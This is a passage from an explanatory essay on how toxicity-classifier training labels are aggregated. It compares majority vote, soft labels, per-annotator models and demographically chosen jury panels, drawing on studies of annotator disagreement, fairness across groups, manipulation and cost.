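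Condorcet's jury theorem implies that if each rater is right less than half the time, a majority vote is less accurate than a single rater. For example, if only 40% of raters recognise a coded insult, a majority vote of five raters will catch it 32% of the time, and larger groups do worse. The theorem also assumes that one answer is correct whatever the raters believe, so it doesn't apply when they disagree about values.

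Independence between voters is also hard to achieve. The council-meeting study combined three classifiers with accuracies of 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2%. If their mistakes had been independent, their majority vote would have been about 94% accurate, but it reached only 87.7% because all three used the same underlying model. Predicted jurors have the same weakness because one model predicts every rating, whereas real raters at least read the comment separately.

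Majority vote also protects against careless annotators. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig and colleagues) notes that developers collect several labels per comment partly because spam and inattention are common. An annotator who clicks at random is usually outvoted, but jury learning treats the random clicks as that annotator's opinions and predicts more of them. In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) criticize methods that train on every individual rating, including Gordon's, for this.

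Under majority vote, each rater has one vote on a comment, and nobody can change its weight after seeing the result. Across a whole dataset, though, some raters have far more influence than others. *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021) found that one annotator had contributed to 5,730 labels, about 28% of the total, in the hate speech dataset HateXplain. In jury learning, that annotator could fill only one seat on a panel.

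### Whose ratings does majority vote discard?

*On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) found that majority labels matched white annotators' answers more closely than Black annotators' answers. Individual annotators' agreement with the majority label, measured by Cohen's kappa, averaged 0.42 for white annotators and 0.37 for Black annotators, a statistically significant difference. The paper found no significant difference by gender or politics.

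The annotators were judging whether texts were positive or negative, not whether they were toxic. The gap is also small compared with the spread within each group (a standard deviation of about 0.26). If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen white annotator would match the majority better than a randomly chosen Black annotator about 55% of the time. Majority vote overrode many annotators of every race, and more than 450 of the 1,481 had very low agreement with it.

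*Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* provides evidence more closely related to toxicity. In Social Bias Frames, where 80% of annotators were white, 17.4% of Black annotators disagreed with a final label at least once, compared with 12% of white annotators. Annotators who rated more posts had more chances to disagree, so the difference between the groups' opinions may be larger or smaller than these figures suggest.

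Chen and Lee counted ratings by group and found that 52% of comments in the Kumar dataset had no Black rater, so the majority vote on those comments included no Black opinion. Only 1.5% had three or more Black raters, enough to win a vote among five people, while 84% had at least three white raters. Jury learning can fill this gap by predicting how absent raters would have judged a comment, but these predictions are still guesses.

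Disagreement also depends on which labels raters can choose. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) studied HateXplain, a dataset in which three crowdworkers labelled each of 20,148 posts as hate speech, offensive or normal. The crowdworkers disagreed on almost half of the posts. In 405 of the 950 disputed posts in the test set (42.6%), they split only between "hate speech" and "offensive". That share would have been at most a third if disputes were spread evenly over the three possible pairs of labels, so disputes were moderately concentrated on this pair.

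The annotators had also highlighted the words that justified their choices. In 58% of the pairs who labelled these posts differently, both people highlighted more than half of the words that either had highlighted. This suggests they noticed the same insult but drew the line between offence and hatred in different places. HateXplain doesn't include the annotators' demographics, so the researchers couldn't tell whether that line differs between groups, and couldn't test jury learning.

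These disputes would disappear on a scale where both labels count as toxic. They matter to a platform that removes hate speech but leaves merely offensive posts up, because a two-to-one vote then decides whether the platform removes a post.

### Does a different mix of people protect users better?

Chen and Lee's simulation offers the most direct evidence on who benefits when a team's demographic mix changes. They built teams that matched real populations and measured how much each team reduced the toxicity that each group perceived. A team that resembled the US population reduced it by 17.5% for women and 14.9% for men. A team that matched Reddit's moderators, three quarters of whom are men, reduced it by 12.1% for women and 15.0% for men.

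But a representative team did not protect everyone equally. With every team, Black users had the smallest reduction of any racial group, between 10.6% and 13.5%. Lesbian, gay and bisexual users had reductions of 9.3% to 11.4%, compared with 14% to 18% for other users. A small group is still a minority on a representative team, so the team leaves up much of what only that group finds toxic.

Changing the voting rule didn't remove the gap either. When a majority of five people decided, the reduction for Black users was 4.1 to 5.6 percentage points smaller than for white users, depending on the team. When one objection out of five was enough to remove content, the gap grew to between 6.9 and 12 points. That rule lets a single minority member remove content, but it lets everyone else do the same.

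Chen and Lee suggest jury learning as a promising response because it lets someone give a group more than its proportional share, but their own work also reveals a difficulty with it. To simulate votes by people who hadn't rated a comment, they trained a model of individual respondents inspired by Gordon's. On the most toxic comments, the model predicted differences between groups' removal decisions that were only about half as large as the real ones. Adjusting the predictions to each group's observed removal rates recovered 69% to 81% of the difference. Gordon and colleagues describe no such correction. If their model also makes groups look too similar, adding four simulated Black jurors changes a verdict less than adding four real ones would.

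A panel chosen by demographics can also fail to represent the relevant opinions. *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) tested this on simulated citizens' assemblies, which are panels that advise on policy. Quotas for level of concern reliably reproduced how concerned the wider pool was, but demographic quotas didn't, whether or not they included political party. A moderation panel could likewise have quotas for views on toxic posts, which Kumar's survey recorded.

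Thebault-Spieker, Venkatagiri and colleagues (2023), in *Diverse Perspectives Can Mitigate Political Bias in Crowdsourced Content Moderation*, report a more encouraging result for mixed groups. They asked 468 Mechanical Turk workers whether posts from accounts linked to a Russian disinformation campaign were political, and compared the answers with labels by experts on the research team. They then grouped the workers' answers to form teams of two or three, and accepted a label if at least one member chose it. Politically mixed teams had more than twice the odds of matching the expert labels, compared with teams whose members shared an affiliation.

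This result doesn't deserve much weight, for several reasons. Whether a post is political is less a matter of opinion than whether it is toxic. A team of two is less likely to be mixed than a team of three, so the mixed teams were probably larger on average. The published figures are also hard to reconcile. If one "yes" is enough to label a post political, a team should catch at least as many political posts as a typical member would alone, but the share caught fell from about 72% for individuals to about 40% for teams.

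### Methods between the two

Several methods keep more information than majority vote without requiring an evaluator to choose a panel. They differ in what data they need, which matters because many developers release only labels merged across annotators.

| Method | What the dataset must include | Who chooses whose ratings count | Result for the ten-rater comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | One merged label per comment | Nobody | Non-toxic |
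| Keeping the spread of ratings | The share of raters behind each label | Nobody, but someone sets a threshold | 40% toxic |
| Predicting each annotator, then voting | Individual ratings with anonymous IDs | Nobody | Non-toxic |
| Equal weight for each group | Individual ratings and traits | A developer, once | Toxic (mean 1.63) |
| Asking only the target group | Individual ratings and traits | Software, for each comment | Toxic (mean 3) |
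| Jury learning | Individual ratings, IDs and traits | An evaluator | Non-toxic with three seats, toxic with four |

"Nobody" is not quite accurate, since someone always recruits the annotators, but in those rows nobody decides afterwards that one annotator should count for more than another.

A developer can train a model to predict a soft label, which is the share of people who would call a comment toxic. A soft label of 40% is more accurate than "non-toxic", but a platform still has to keep or remove the comment. A 50% threshold gives the same result as majority vote and keeps it, while a 30% threshold removes it. Gordon and colleagues object that a soft label shows how many people disagree, but not who they are. A comment that upsets almost every member of one small group can have the same soft label as one that upsets a few people from every group.

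Soft labels are also noisy when few people rate each comment. If 40% of the population finds a comment toxic, the share among five random raters typically differs from 40% by about 22 percentage points. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) found in *Same Target, Different Basins* that a model learned better from separate votes than from their average when each image had only a few labels. With many labels per image, both methods worked equally well. In Muhumuza's experiment, a model trained on soft labels was no more accurate on disputed posts than one trained on majority labels.

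Shortly before jury learning, *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) trained a language model with a separate output for each of 18 annotators who had labelled posts from the social network Gab as hate speech or not. The model predicted all 18 annotators' labels for a new post and took a majority vote. Its F1 score for matching the real majority was 0.595, compared with 0.573 for a model trained directly on majority labels. Training took 22 minutes instead of 20.

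Those annotators had labelled about 4,800 posts each. On a second dataset, about emotions, many annotators had labelled far fewer, and the method beat the ordinary model on only two of six emotions. After the researchers dropped annotators with 1,000 labels or fewer, the method beat it on four, though the scores overlapped. Most of Kumar's annotators rated only about twenty comments.

Newer versions use large language models. In *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) gave a model examples of an annotator's earlier answers and asked it to predict that person's next one. Combining the predictions also produced competitive soft labels. They had entered a competition on learning from disagreement, which Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) describe in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*. The competition's four datasets covered irony, sarcasm, paraphrase and logical inference,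 but not toxicity.

If a model predicts every annotator's label and then takes a majority vote, the minority is still outvoted. But the individual predictions can help identify votes close enough to need human review. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues found that disagreement among the predicted annotators matched real disagreement better than the usual measures of a model's confidence did. Similarly, Muhumuza and colleagues found that when their majority-label model was wrong about a HateXplain post that was borderline between hatred and offence, its average confidence was 71%, compared with 50% for a model of individual annotators.

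The individual model was less accurate on disputed posts, at 54.5% compared with 57.9% for the other model. But the researchers scored both models against the majority label, which is an odd standard for a method meant to preserve minority opinions.

Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024), in *Whose Preferences?*, trained a separate classifier on each demographic group's answers and gave the classifiers equal weight. For the ten-rater comment, this would average the group's 3 with the outsiders' 0.25, the same as giving the group six of twelve seats. A developer has to decide which groups get a classifier, but only once rather than for each comment.

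Lerner's annotators compared pairs of similar comments about different groups and judged whether it would be unfair to delete only one. Classifiers each trained on one group's answers, when combined, predicted the answers of people who belonged to several groups better than a single classifier that weighted every answer equally. But a classifier trained on one group's answers usually wasn't the best at predicting that group. The benefit may therefore come more from keeping groups with many answers from dominating, as the researchers suggest, than from capturing what each group thinks.

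Ivey and colleagues' program, NUTMEG, infers one label per group while estimating how often each annotator answers carelessly. They tested it on simulated data in which 20% of annotators belonged to a minority and five people labelled each item. As the groups' opinions diverged, majority vote stayed accurate for the majority but became steadily less accurate for the minority, mostly because minority annotators would make up at least three of the five people labelling an item only about 6% of the time. NUTMEG recovered most of both groups' labels, but the simulation gave everyone in a group the same true opinion, unlike in real groups.

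Population figures, rather than the evaluator, can also determine the makeup of the panel. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), a paper on training chatbots from people's preferences, compared panels drawn by lot to match the population with the full, unrepresentative pool of raters. Models trained on the representative panels' preferences ranked higher. A group that makes up a fifth of the population, though, would have two or three of the twelve seats on such a panel, and the ten-rater comment would stay up.

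### Consistency, manipulation and cost

Majority labels can change depending on who rates a comment. If each rater has a 40% chance of calling the ten-rater comment toxic, a majority of five new raters would call it toxic 32% of the time. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues point out that two posts with the same offensive phrase can therefore get opposite labels because different people rated them, which gives a model contradictory training data. Across repeated runs, their majority-trained model's F1 score varied by 0.012, compared with 0.002 for their model of individual raters.

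After training, an ordinary classifier gives a comment the same label no matter who runs it, but an evaluator can change a jury model's label by choosing a different panel.

Jury learning makes it easier for an evaluator to steer the labels, and it also gives annotators a new way to manipulate them. Annotators report their own traits, so they can gain influence by claiming a rare one.

Suppose a panel reserves three seats for non-binary jurors and four for women. The Kumar dataset has about 170 non-binary annotators and almost 9,000 women, so each non-binary annotator has a 1.8% chance of sitting on a given panel, while each woman has a chance of less than 0.05%. A woman who falsely described herself as non-binary would be nearly 40 times as likely to sit, whereas under majority vote she would gain nothing by doing so.

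Organisers of citizens' assemblies have the same problem, since volunteers self-report the traits that determine their chances of selection. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) measures how much a person can gain by lying. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) notes that under two established ways of drawing a panel, liars can raise their chances almost to certainty as the pool grows. It proposes a more random method that limits this. Jury learning already draws at random within each group, which prevents one liar from being sure of a seat but doesn't stop liars from entering the group.

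Kumar's annotators had little reason to lie about their traits, because they answered before anyone had proposed jury learning. Annotators recruited after a platform published its panel would be more likely to lie, because they would know which traits the platform was looking for.

Jury learning doesn't necessarily need more ratings than majority vote. Gordon and colleagues designed it for datasets of the usual size, plus a short survey of each annotator. Lerner and colleagues paid about $4,000 for 1,000 people to judge 20 pairs of comments each, or roughly 20 cents per judgement. At that price, the half-million ratings in Kumar's dataset would cost a little over $100,000 under either method, though rating one comment probably takes less time than comparing two. Running a jury model takes more computation, because it predicts a rating for every annotator instead of one label.

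The extra cost of a chosen panel over majority vote is largest when an evaluator wants annotators the dataset lacks, because majority vote can use whoever is available. A developer whose dataset has only merged labels can't add annotator information later and would have to pay for new ratings.
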